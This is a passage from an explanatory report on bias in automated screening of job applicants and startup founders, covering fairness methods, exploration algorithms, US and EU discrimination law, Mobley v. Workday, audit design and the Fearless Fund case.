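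Lenders mostly search less thoroughly than this. The people Black and colleagues interviewed usually described removing one input at a time and retraining. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1 to 2% of the best. Executives can refuse the fairer model, and some modelling teams accept no loss of performance. One interviewee complained that lenders let a model's performance decay by 2.5 or 5% before retraining it, yet reject a similar loss that would reduce disparity.

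Using a protected trait to correct a model can itself legally be disparate treatment, for example if a fund sets a lower cut-off for women. Many lenders therefore keep race and sex data away from the people who build their models. Some also withhold the test results, so a modeller may learn that a model failed but not why. One institution lets its modellers use an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because someone who ran it 150 times could in effect work out the demographic data. These precautions rule out many of the correction methods that researchers consider more effective.

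### Lowering the cut-off or drawing at random

The main drawback of lowering the cut-off is the extra reading time. In the earlier example with calibrated scores, a fund that read about 300 of 2,000 files found 58 of the 150 successes, including eight of the 50 successful women. On the same assumptions, reading 600 files would find about 91 successes, including 18 of the women, and would raise the impact ratio from 0.19 to 0.31. At the 44.7 minutes that Sapphire's analysts spend on an application, the extra reading would take one person nearly six weeks.

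There is some evidence that human screeners are too strict. The company that Li and colleagues studied assigned applicants to recruiters at random. A lenient recruiter (at the 75th percentile) passed 50% more applicants than a strict one (at the 25th), but the applicants whom strict recruiters passed were no more likely to be hired.

A fund that cannot read more files can fill some of its places at random from the founders its model rejected. If it filled the last 30 of its 300 places this way, it would lose about four successes and gain one or two. About 17 of the 30 founders would be women. The fund would also get evidence on founders it would otherwise not have seen, though one or two successes a year is very little to go on.

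### Exploration

A random draw treats all rejected founders alike. Exploration instead chooses people the model knows little about, because their results will teach it the most. Li and colleagues used an upper confidence bound method, which scores each applicant by an optimistic estimate:

score = predicted chance of success + exploration bonus

The bonus is larger when an applicant's features are rare in the training data. For a model with a single yes-or-no feature, it works out as

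bonus = 1.96 × |x − s| / √( n × s × (1 − s) )

Here n is the number of past applicants, s is the share of them who have the feature, and x is 1 if the new applicant has it and 0 if not. The factor 1.96 sets the weight on exploration.

Suppose a fund knows how 1,000 past founders turned out, and 50 of them had worked in hospitals. Ines Duarte, the invented pharmacist, gets a bonus of 0.27, while a founder without hospital experience gets 0.01. If the model gives Duarte a 5% chance and the other founder 15%, adding the bonuses brings their scores to 0.32 and 0.16, so Duarte ranks first. After the fund has seen results for another 100 founders from hospitals, the bonus falls to 0.15 and the prediction counts for more. The full method calculates the bonus from all features together, so a white man with an unusual career can also earn a large one.

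The data covered 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. The company rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés and hired about 10% of those it interviewed. Li and colleagues trained their models on the first two years of data and compared them on the rest. Each model chose as many applicants as the recruiters had chosen. The standard model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired.

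| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models beat the recruiters on quality by a wide margin. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The standard model halved their share of interviewees, while the exploring model more than doubled it, with a hiring yield five points lower than the standard model's. Li and colleagues also tried a standard model with quotas that matched the applicant pool. Its yield was only about 10%, because it had to choose roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant from every 100 who applied, however strong that group's applicants were at the time.

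The researchers ran a simulation on old records, not a live trial. For applicants whom the recruiters had never interviewed, they estimated the hiring rate from interviewed people with similar résumés. Strict and lenient recruiters had similar results, which suggests that recruiters had no useful private information and so supports this method. Hiring decisions also reflect the company's own judgement, and there were too few performance ratings to show who did the job well.

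Neither model visibly improved over the 16 months of the test, so the extra diversity came from the exploration bonus, not from learning. Learning appeared only in a further simulation, where the researchers made one group's applicants steadily stronger and the exploring model detected the change much sooner than the standard one. When they made a group weaker, the exploring model selected far fewer applicants from that group, so exploration does not guarantee any group a share of the selections.

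### A live experiment

Cowgill tested a standard model on real applicants for software engineering jobs at a large company. The algorithm scored about 40,000 people and estimated that about 800 had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company automatically gave interviews to a random half of those 800 and sent the other half through its usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

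Candidates whom only the algorithm would have chosen were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those whom both the algorithm and the human screeners approved. They were also 18% more likely to accept the offer, and more productive once hired. The gains came from non-traditional candidates, such as graduates of non-elite colleges and people without referrals or experience. The paper is an unfinished draft missing some result tables, so its headline figures are more reliable than its details.

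An ordinary model trained on past decisions therefore widened access in one company and narrowed it in another. Cowgill attributes the widening to inconsistency among human screeners. A tired or generous recruiter sometimes interviews a person whom colleagues would reject, and the model can learn from how that person does. If every screener always rejects the same kinds of applicants, the model has no data to correct the bias. The amount of data may also matter. Cowgill's algorithm trained on several hundred thousand applications, while the models of Li and colleagues started from 2,617 interviews, few of them with Black or Hispanic applicants. Founder datasets are closer in size to the second.

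### Exploration in a venture fund

Li and colleagues mention investing as a possible use of exploration but did not test it. In theory, exploration suits venture capital well. Suppose a familiar kind of founder has a 2% chance of returning 100 times the investment, and an unfamiliar kind has either no chance or a 4% chance, with equal probability. A first investment in either kind has the same expected return. But a fund that learns the unfamiliar kind's true chance can stop if it is zero, or keep investing at twice the expected return if it is 4%. A failed experiment loses at most the money invested, and at the screening stage it takes only a meeting.

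A fund that invests in an unfamiliar kind of founder will find it hard to learn how often they succeed. A startup can take 8 to 12 years to show its result, and by then the market has changed. To have an 80% chance of telling a 4% success rate from a 2% one, the fund would need about 480 such investments, which would take 120 years at four deals a year. Later funding rounds and partners' opinions after meetings are faster signals, but they bring investors' preferences back into the data. The fund could learn more quickly by tracking the founders it rejects and pooling results with other funds.

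### What funds claim about diversity

Some investors say software has already made their portfolios more diverse. The best-known figures come from Social Capital, whose online platform took founders' transaction data and could return a funding decision within hours. *How Algorithms Can Diversify the Startup Pool* (Hernandez, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2019) reports that women owned 42% of the startups it selected, and that the founders came from 12 countries and more than half were nonwhite. One of the firm's partners called the result evidence that the traditional process perpetuates bias.

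These figures describe who got money but not who applied. If women owned 42% of the startups that applied, the impact ratio was 1, and if they owned 60%, it was 0.48. An open online form also attracts different founders than a partner's contacts would, so the form may explain the figures rather than the algorithm. Hernandez and colleagues warn that self-reporting is unreliable and found no systematic research on reducing algorithmic bias against minority founders. Another firm, Follow[the]Seed, says its algorithm does not use founders' gender or religion, but this describes the algorithm's inputs, not its results.

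There is better evidence from hiring that software can reduce disparity. In a recruitment field experiment, Mallory Avery and co-authors found that showing evaluators the applicants' AI scores closed a gender gap in their assessments. Using AI also narrowed the gap between men's and women's rates of completing the application, but that cannot help founders who, like Duarte, never apply. Crumling's study of venture firms that hired data scientists is stronger evidence than any fund's own announcement, but it does not show that more women or Black founders got funding.

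## Discrimination law for automated hiring

Most of the law on automated screening grew out of US cases on hiring tests, beginning with a Supreme Court ruling in 1971. It protects job applicants, so few of the rules below bind a venture fund directly.

### How a disparate-impact case works

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate statutes cover age and disability. Title VII did not originally mention neutral rules with unequal results, but the Supreme Court interpreted it to cover them in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and neither was closely related to job performance. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate,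 the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had been concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

The Court narrowed disparate impact in 1989 in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio*, a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where the cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and the other staff mostly white. It held that such figures do not prove disparate impact by themselves, and that the person suing must identify the practice that causes the gap and disprove the employer's business reasons. Congress reversed the last requirement in 1991 and wrote disparate impact into Title VII. This history comes from *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the government. The office opposes the doctrine in its usual form, but its outline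 of the current three-step test follows the statute.

Suppose an insurer uses a screening model to shortlist claims handlers. The model passes 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 180 of 1,000 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.6.

A rejected applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The statistical part is easy here, because a gap that large among 2,000 people would almost never arise by chance. She must also show that the model caused the gap, rather than something else, such as the recruiters who hold the interviews. If nobody can separate the effects of the model's many inputs, the 1991 amendment lets her treat the whole process as one practice, which helps when even the software's makers cannot fully explain it.

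The insurer must then prove that the model is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Employers usually offer a validation study, which compares people's scores with how well they later did the job. An insurer that trained its model to copy its recruiters' past choices would struggle to prove this, because the model's agreement with recruiters is not evidence that the applicants it favors handle claims well.

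If the insurer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative with a smaller gap that the insurer refuses to adopt, such as another version of the same model. The Office of Legal Counsel writes that the alternative must be "equally effective", adding those words in brackets when it quotes the statute because they come from court decisions and not from the text. A judge who applies them strictly could reject a much fairer version of a model because it finds one fewer success than the original, as version B did in the earlier example.

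### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the order requires the EEOC, the agency that enforces Title VII, to remove such claims from its enforcement work, including by dropping lawsuits. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the EEOC had told its staff to close any remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. In October 2026 the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening out applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

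The federal withdrawal from disparate-impact enforcement has gone furthest under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025) describes the December 2025 rule that ended the Justice Department's enforcement of these cases. The transport, agriculture, labour and interior departments have made similar changes, according to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm. HR Dive notes that individuals cannot sue for disparate impact under Title VI, so nobody can bring these cases in an agency's place once it withdraws.

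Title VII is different because rejected applicants can sue under it themselves. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion could make their cases harder to win if judges adopt it. It declares the EEOC's 1978 guidelines unconstitutional and would let an employer justify a practice by showing that it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Almost any model with some predictive power would meet that standard. The opinion also presumes that aptitude tests are related to the job, which is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court ruled against an employer's use of a general intelligence test.

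The opinion's main argument is that fear of lawsuits pushes employers to choose people by race. It relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former officials of the agencies replied that this holding reconciled Title VII's bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Existing precedent favours the former officials, although the Supreme Court could later adopt Scalia's view.

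The dispute affects anyone who tries to reduce a model's disparities. The majority in *Ricci* accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. On that reading, a developer can compare versions of a model and pick the fairest before launch, but takes a legal risk by changing the results after seeing who failed. The Office of Legal Counsel would count even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

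Epstein Becker Green, another employment law firm, stresses that the opinion binds only the EEOC and changes neither the statute nor any court ruling. The same is true of the agency's plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC's published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal reached the White House for review. Employers would still be unwise to stop comparing selection rates across groups. Ogletree Deakins warns that the statistics that once supported a disparate-impact claim can serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, which the EEOC still pursues.

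### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important private suit began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company whose software many large employers use to collect and sort job applications. Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using the software and that all of them rejected him. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability, but did not sue the employers.

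Title VII binds employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, so Mobley had to argue that Workday, a software company, fell into one of those categories. In January 2024 the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the complaint because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. Mobley amended the complaint to argue that Workday was an indirect employer or an agent.

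Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory that July, in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that Workday's customers had allegedly handed over a traditional hiring function, deciding whom to reject. Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than only applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". On this reasoning, a program that only removes applicants without a driving licence, at the employer's request, would probably not make its vendor an agent. The ruling means that a vendor can be liable under Title VII alongside its customers, but it decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, would be enough to support the agent theory.

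The EEOC filed a brief in support of Mobley, although Seyfarth Shaw finds that the agency had never itself sued an employer over AI.

In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a preliminary collective action, which people must opt in to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards. Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone, but the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) points out that its Candidate Skills Match tool compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Workday also warned that the group could include "hundreds of millions" of people. Judge Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep the victims from hearing about the case. The order does not find that the tools treat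 older people worse, because a plaintiff needs only substantial allegations at this stage.

The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools draw on pymetrics, the game-based screening company whose records Bommasani and colleagues studied. Workday told the court that the connecting feature only links to other companies' products.

In January 2026 Workday argued that the age statute protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view, HR Dive reports, but the California district court ruled the other way in 2017. Judge Lin decided Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the latest complaint on 6 March 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up the effect as "not much, carry on". The age claim was still pending in the autumn.

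More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims based on race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday filed its opposition and moved to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that each customer switches the features on and configures them. Workday also argues that hiring managers make the decisions, so a court would have to consider job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

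Workday also compares the plaintiffs' experience at 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features with their experience at nearly 500 that had not. In both groups, the plaintiffs were rejected or heard nothing. This is a fair response to the claim that 100 rejections prove an algorithm is biased, but it is weak evidence that the features are harmless. Most applications fail at any employer, so the comparison would hardly reveal a tool that lowered an older applicant's chances from 3% to 2%. The proper test is to compare the scores of older and younger applicants. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over do not include it. An expert could perhaps estimate ages from graduation years on résumés, much as US lenders estimate race from surnames.

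The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The main question will be whether the same evidence can decide every applicant's claim. In 2025 Judge Lin thought it could, because all the applicants had allegedly faced the same system. If the system's effects differ from job to job, as those of pymetrics do, Workday will have a stronger argument for separate trials, even if some jobs show serious discrimination.

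### What states and cities require

No federal statute deals specifically with AI in hiring, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Several states and New York City have written their own rules, which regulate different things.

| Place | What the employer must do | In force |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
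| California, civil-rights regulations | Avoid discriminatory effects from automated systems and keep their data for four years | October 2025 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Avoid discriminatory effects from AI and tell people when it is used | January 2026 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Answer for discrimination even if software made the choice, and from October 2027 disclose how the tool works | October 2026 |
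| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Give notice, keep records and offer human review | January 2027 |

New York City makes employers measure disparities but does not forbid any particular result. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the city's law, although this would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under Title VII. Illinois bans AI that has a discriminatory effect, and specifically the use of postcodes as a proxy for protected groups, but does not make employers test for either.

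California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's anti-discrimination regulations, took a position between the two. Its rules apply existing employment law to automated systems and can treat a vendor that screens applicants as the employer's agent. Mobley had to argue that point from a federal statute that does not mention software. The rules do not require employers to test for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer did so and how good the tests were. Connecticut's civil-rights commission can also consider such tests, though Mills points out that they do not guarantee protection from liability.

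Colorado's law has changed the most. In May 2024 the state passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, which required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and a yearly impact assessment. The legislature delayed the law from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement before the original took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops both the duty of care and the assessments. The new law mostly requires informing people and letting them ask for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it.

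Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes federal pressure as part of the background to Colorado's retreat. A December 2025 executive order opposed state AI laws, and the Justice Department has a task force to challenge them in court. The White House followed with a legislative proposal in March 2026. GLACIS (2026), a compliance site, points out that only Congress or a court can override a state law and that neither had done so by June. The president's opposition therefore does not free employers from these state rules.

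### Weak enforcement in New York

New York's law is the oldest of these, and its record is poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. According to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, the law applies only to tools that play a predominant role in the decision. An employer that believes its managers have the main say can therefore skip the audit, and outsiders have no way to check.

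In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department also misdirected complaints. It has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

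A company's first violation can cost it at most $500. Fines for later violations start at $500 and can reach $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. If the city imposed these penalties, a company that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe more than half a million dollars. But applicants can complain only if they know that software screened them, and they don't know this when an employer fails to give notice.

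### Recruitment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the product before anyone has been harmed. It classes systems for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. It makes an exception for software that does not materially influence a decision, which resembles the gap in New York's law, but the exception never covers a system that profiles people. An employer that scores applicants on their personal characteristics could not avoid the high-risk rules just because a manager makes the final choice.

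Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine the training data for possible bias, write technical documentation, and design the system so that a person can oversee and override it. The provider must also assess whether the system meets these requirements before selling it, and for recruitment tools it does this without an outside auditor.

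The deployer, here the employer, has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it is using the system. An employer that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer and has both sets of duties.

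These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package. The amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software is 2 December 2027, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay is officially meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need. Systems already on the market before the new date will come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch before then.

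EU directives have long banned indirect discrimination, a concept close to disparate impact, in employment, and national courts apply them to software as to any other practice. Until the end of 2027, however, applicants will lack the documentation and logs that would help them prove such discrimination.

A company cannot measure bias by ethnicity without data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments extend this permission.

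### What a New York-style audit would miss

New York's approach could most easily be copied for other kinds of screening because it requires only a table of selection rates and impact ratios. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) describes the basic duty to have a tool audited within the year before its use. The city's detailed rules allow an auditor to pool the records of several employers who use the same tool, and do not require separate results for each position.

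Suppose a vendor's tool screens 200 white and 200 Black applicants for each of ten jobs. For nine jobs, it passes 120 from each group. For the tenth, it passes 120 white and 60 Black applicants.

| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first nine jobs | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
| The tenth job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.50 |
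| Pooled audit | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,140 of 2,000 (57%) | 0.95 |

The vendor publishes an overall ratio of 0.95, which all its customers can cite, including the employer with the tenth job. But that employer's ratio is 0.50, a gap far too large to be chance. Under Title VII, the test is whether a practice is related to "the position in question", so a court would look at the 0.50.

Pooling the figures at pymetrics also hid adverse impact in individual positions. A New York-style audit of the whole company could have been accurate without revealing that impact.

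The rules have a second weakness for tools that produce scores. The auditor counts how many people in each group score above the sample median, regardless of the employer's actual cut-off. But a small difference in average scores produces a larger gap in pass rates when the cut-off is strict. If scores follow a bell curve and one of two equally sized groups averages a fifth of a standard deviation lower, the ratio of the groups' pass rates is 0.85 in the audit but about 0.66 if only the top 5% pass. The audit would therefore be most misleading for the strictest screens, including some run by venture funds.

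The rules allow an auditor to fix both problems by reporting results for each position at its actual cut-off. Many positions would have too few applicants for a reliable figure, as in the pymetrics study, so the audit should also list the positions it could not test. Otherwise, readers may mistake missing results for good ones. The city's rules require results by combinations of race and sex, which can reveal disparities that a comparison of men and women would miss.

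The audits required by the New York law don't cover age or disability, so an employer could comply without checking for age discrimination, the subject of a claim that 15,000 people have joined against Workday. An auditor may also omit any racial group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If a city copied this rule for founder screening, and Black founders applied in the same proportion as investors have funded them, the audit could leave them out.

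## Which discrimination laws reach investors and lenders

Hiring law protects job applicants, but founders pitching to investors are not applying for jobs. Suppose the software that rejected Ines Duarte, the fictional pharmacist, marked her down because she is a woman. No federal statute deals with discrimination in equity investment, so she would have to rely on a law written for workers, borrowers or parties to a contract. The table shows the legal position, as of December 2026, of a founder refused equity investment by a biased model.

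| Law | Could the founder use it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US, employment) | No | The investor is not her employer |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US, lending) | No, but she could if she had been refused a loan | Selling shares creates no debt |
| Section 1981 (US, contracts) | Only for race, with proof of intent | It covers contracts of every kind but no other trait |
| California and New York civil-rights law | Possibly, with proof of intent | Both forbid some refusals to do business |
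| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Probably not | It covers "financial or lending services" |
| EU AI Act | No | It lists credit scoring of people, not equity investment |
| EU and UK equality law | Uncertain | Investing may not be a service to the public |

### Employment law

*Women Venture Capitalists Fight Gender Discrimination in Lending*, a blog post by the law firm Eisenberg & Baum, points out that Title VII governs employers and employees. A founder works for her own company, not for the investor who buys part of it. Title VII also exempts employers with fewer than 15 employees. The average venture firm in the survey by Gompers and colleagues had 14, so many funds are exempt even when they hire their own staff.

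*Black start-up founders say venture capitalists are racist* (Albergotti, 2020) described Black entrepreneurs who heard racist comments from investors and then lost the deal. Employment lawyers said that these entrepreneurs might have had a discrimination case if they had been applying for a job. Similarly, The Boston Globe (2019) reported that Massachusetts laws on workplace discrimination and harassment generally did not apply to investors. State senator Cindy Friedman and other lawmakers proposed a bill to hold investors to the same rules as employers.

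### Lending law covers loans but not shares

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Eisenberg & Baum doubt that the Act applies to dealings between businesses. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Act, lists business credit among the transactions covered by Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*).

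Under the Act, credit means a right to put off paying a debt. A fund that buys shares has no right to get its money back, so there is no debt. ACT | The App Association's *Lending Discrimination* (2021), from a trade group for app developers, makes the same distinction but names one exception, venture debt, which is usually a three- to four-year loan or equipment lease for a startup that already has venture investors. The Act applies when a bank makes such a loan. The trade group thinks it may not apply to other lenders, but the Act covers anyone who regularly extends credit, a description that fits a specialist venture-debt fund well.

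Many seed investors use a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares at the next funding round. A founder could argue that the note is a debt, so the Act applies. The investor would reply that neither side expects repayment. Other investors use a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), which creates no debt. Whether a founder can challenge a refusal under the Act may therefore depend on whether the fund uses notes or SAFEs.

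### The end of the effects test

For decades, a lending practice could be unlawful under Regulation B's "effects test" because of its disparate impact. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing the test. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule unchanged on 22 April 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. The CFPB now maintains that the Act forbids only intentional discrimination.

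The CFPB argues mainly from the Act's wording. As KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains, the agency concludes that the ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a trait does not refer to the effects of an action. Title VII, by contrast, forbids practices that "adversely affect" workers because of a trait, and the Supreme Court has treated such language as a sign that effects count. The old Regulation B supported the opposite conclusion about credit with evidence that Congress had *Griggs*, the 1971 hiring case, in mind when it legislated on credit.

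Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The publication expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, where a conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

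Suppose a venture lender's model approves 12% of companies led by men and 6% of those led by women, an impact ratio of 0.5. Before July, a rejected founder could use that gap to make the lender justify the model. Under the new rule, she must show that the lender treated her worse because she is a woman. She can still argue in court that the Act itself covers disparate impact, because federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But even if she wins that argument, the Act shields a lender that followed an official rule in good faith, including a rule that a court later strikes down.

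Evidence is also becoming scarcer. In 2010 Congress required lenders to collect data on applications from small businesses, including the owners' race and sex. In May 2026 the CFPB removed loan prices and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report. Without the reasons, a researcher may see that women's companies got fewer loans but can't tell whether lenders gave similar men the same reasons.

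States can continue enforcement on their own, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with the student lender Earnest. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature has passed a bill to step up the state's enforcement against lending and housing discrimination.

### Race and the right to contract

Section 1981, which Congress passed as part of the Civil Rights Act of 1866 to protect formerly enslaved people, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". An investment agreement is a contract, and the Supreme Court has held that the statute also protects people who are trying to make one, so it is the federal law that comes closest to covering a refused investment. It covers only race, however, so Duarte could not use it to claim sex discrimination.

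The founder must also prove intent and causation. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a Black entrepreneur's television company sued Comcast for refusing to carry its channels. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that the refusal would not have happened but for race. Showing that race was one factor is not enough. The plaintiff must also plausibly allege this at the start, before a court orders the defendant to hand over its records.

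To see how the test would apply to a screening model, suppose the model takes three points off the score of anyone with a distinctively Black name, and the cut-off is 68. A founder who would otherwise have scored 70 gets 67, so race decided the outcome. Another who would have scored 60 gets 57 and has no case, because he would have failed anyway. A swap audit would distinguish these two founders, but a rejected founder would need access to the fund's model and prompt to run one.

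Intent is harder to prove, because nobody at the fund chose the three-point penalty. A founder could argue that software which scores people by race is itself disparate treatment, whatever its owner intended. The argument would be stronger if the fund had seen the audit and kept the model. Even then, the Supreme Court has held in constitutional cases that knowing about an unequal effect is different from intending it. If the gap comes from a neutral feature such as school rank, the founder has no claim under Section 1981.

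If a fund finds a founder by scraping, she may also have no refusal to complain about, because she has not tried to make a contract with the fund.

### The Fearless Fund case

The best-known use of Section 1981 in venture capital was against Fearless Fund, an Atlanta firm that invests in companies led by women of colour. Its charitable arm ran the Strivers Grant Contest, which offered each of four winners $20,000, digital tools and mentoring. Entrants had to be Black women living legally in the United States, and Black women had to own at least 51% of the business. Three judges scored each entry on the strength of the business, the planned use of the money and the potential for growth.

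In August 2023 the American Alliance for Equal Rights sued Fearless Fund Management on behalf of three business owners who were not Black women. The Alliance's president, Edward Blum, was also behind the case that ended affirmative action in college admissions. The trial judge refused to halt the contest, reasoning that the First Amendment might protect it as a form of expression. An appeals panel temporarily blocked the contest that September. On 3 June 2024 the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the Alliance by two votes to one in *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund Management, LLC* (2024).

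The first of Fearless's three main arguments was that the grants were gifts, not contracts. The original rules had included a statement in capital letters that entrants were agreeing to a contract, but Fearless deleted that statement soon after the Alliance sued. The judges held that the wording made no difference. The grants were contracts because winners received money and mentoring in exchange for letting Fearless use their ideas, names and images and agreeing to arbitrate disputes.

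Fearless also relied on the Supreme Court's exception for private programmes that remedy racial imbalance in employment. Such a programme must not completely bar people of other races. The judges assumed without deciding that the exception could apply outside employment, but found that the contest did not qualify because it was open only to Black women. Fearless argued that other people could raise money elsewhere. The majority rejected this argument because it would let any funder discriminate as long as other funders did not. By the same reasoning, a fund that turned founders away because they were Black could not defend itself by pointing to other funds.

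The majority held that the First Amendment protects advocating discrimination but not practising it. The judges wrote that if excluding applicants by race were protected expression, every act of race discrimination would be too. That part of the ruling would also make it hard for an investor to claim that refusing to fund someone because of their race is free speech.

Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented because she thought the three owners had not shown that they really meant to enter the contest. She compared them to footballers faking an injury. She also cited research showing that companies founded by Black women had received far less than 1% of venture funding in recent years.

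The two sides settled on 11 September 2024. Fearless permanently closed the contest, according to the American Alliance for Equal Rights (2024), which had suggested opening it to women of other races instead. The other terms are private, according to Law360's *What VC Fund Settlement Means For DEI Grant Programs*. Ben Crump, a lawyer for the fund, argued in ABC News' *Fearless Fund drops grant program for Black women business owners* that settling had avoided a Supreme Court ruling that could have ended race-based funding altogether. Alphonso David, another of its lawyers, said the settlement would not affect the firm's investments.

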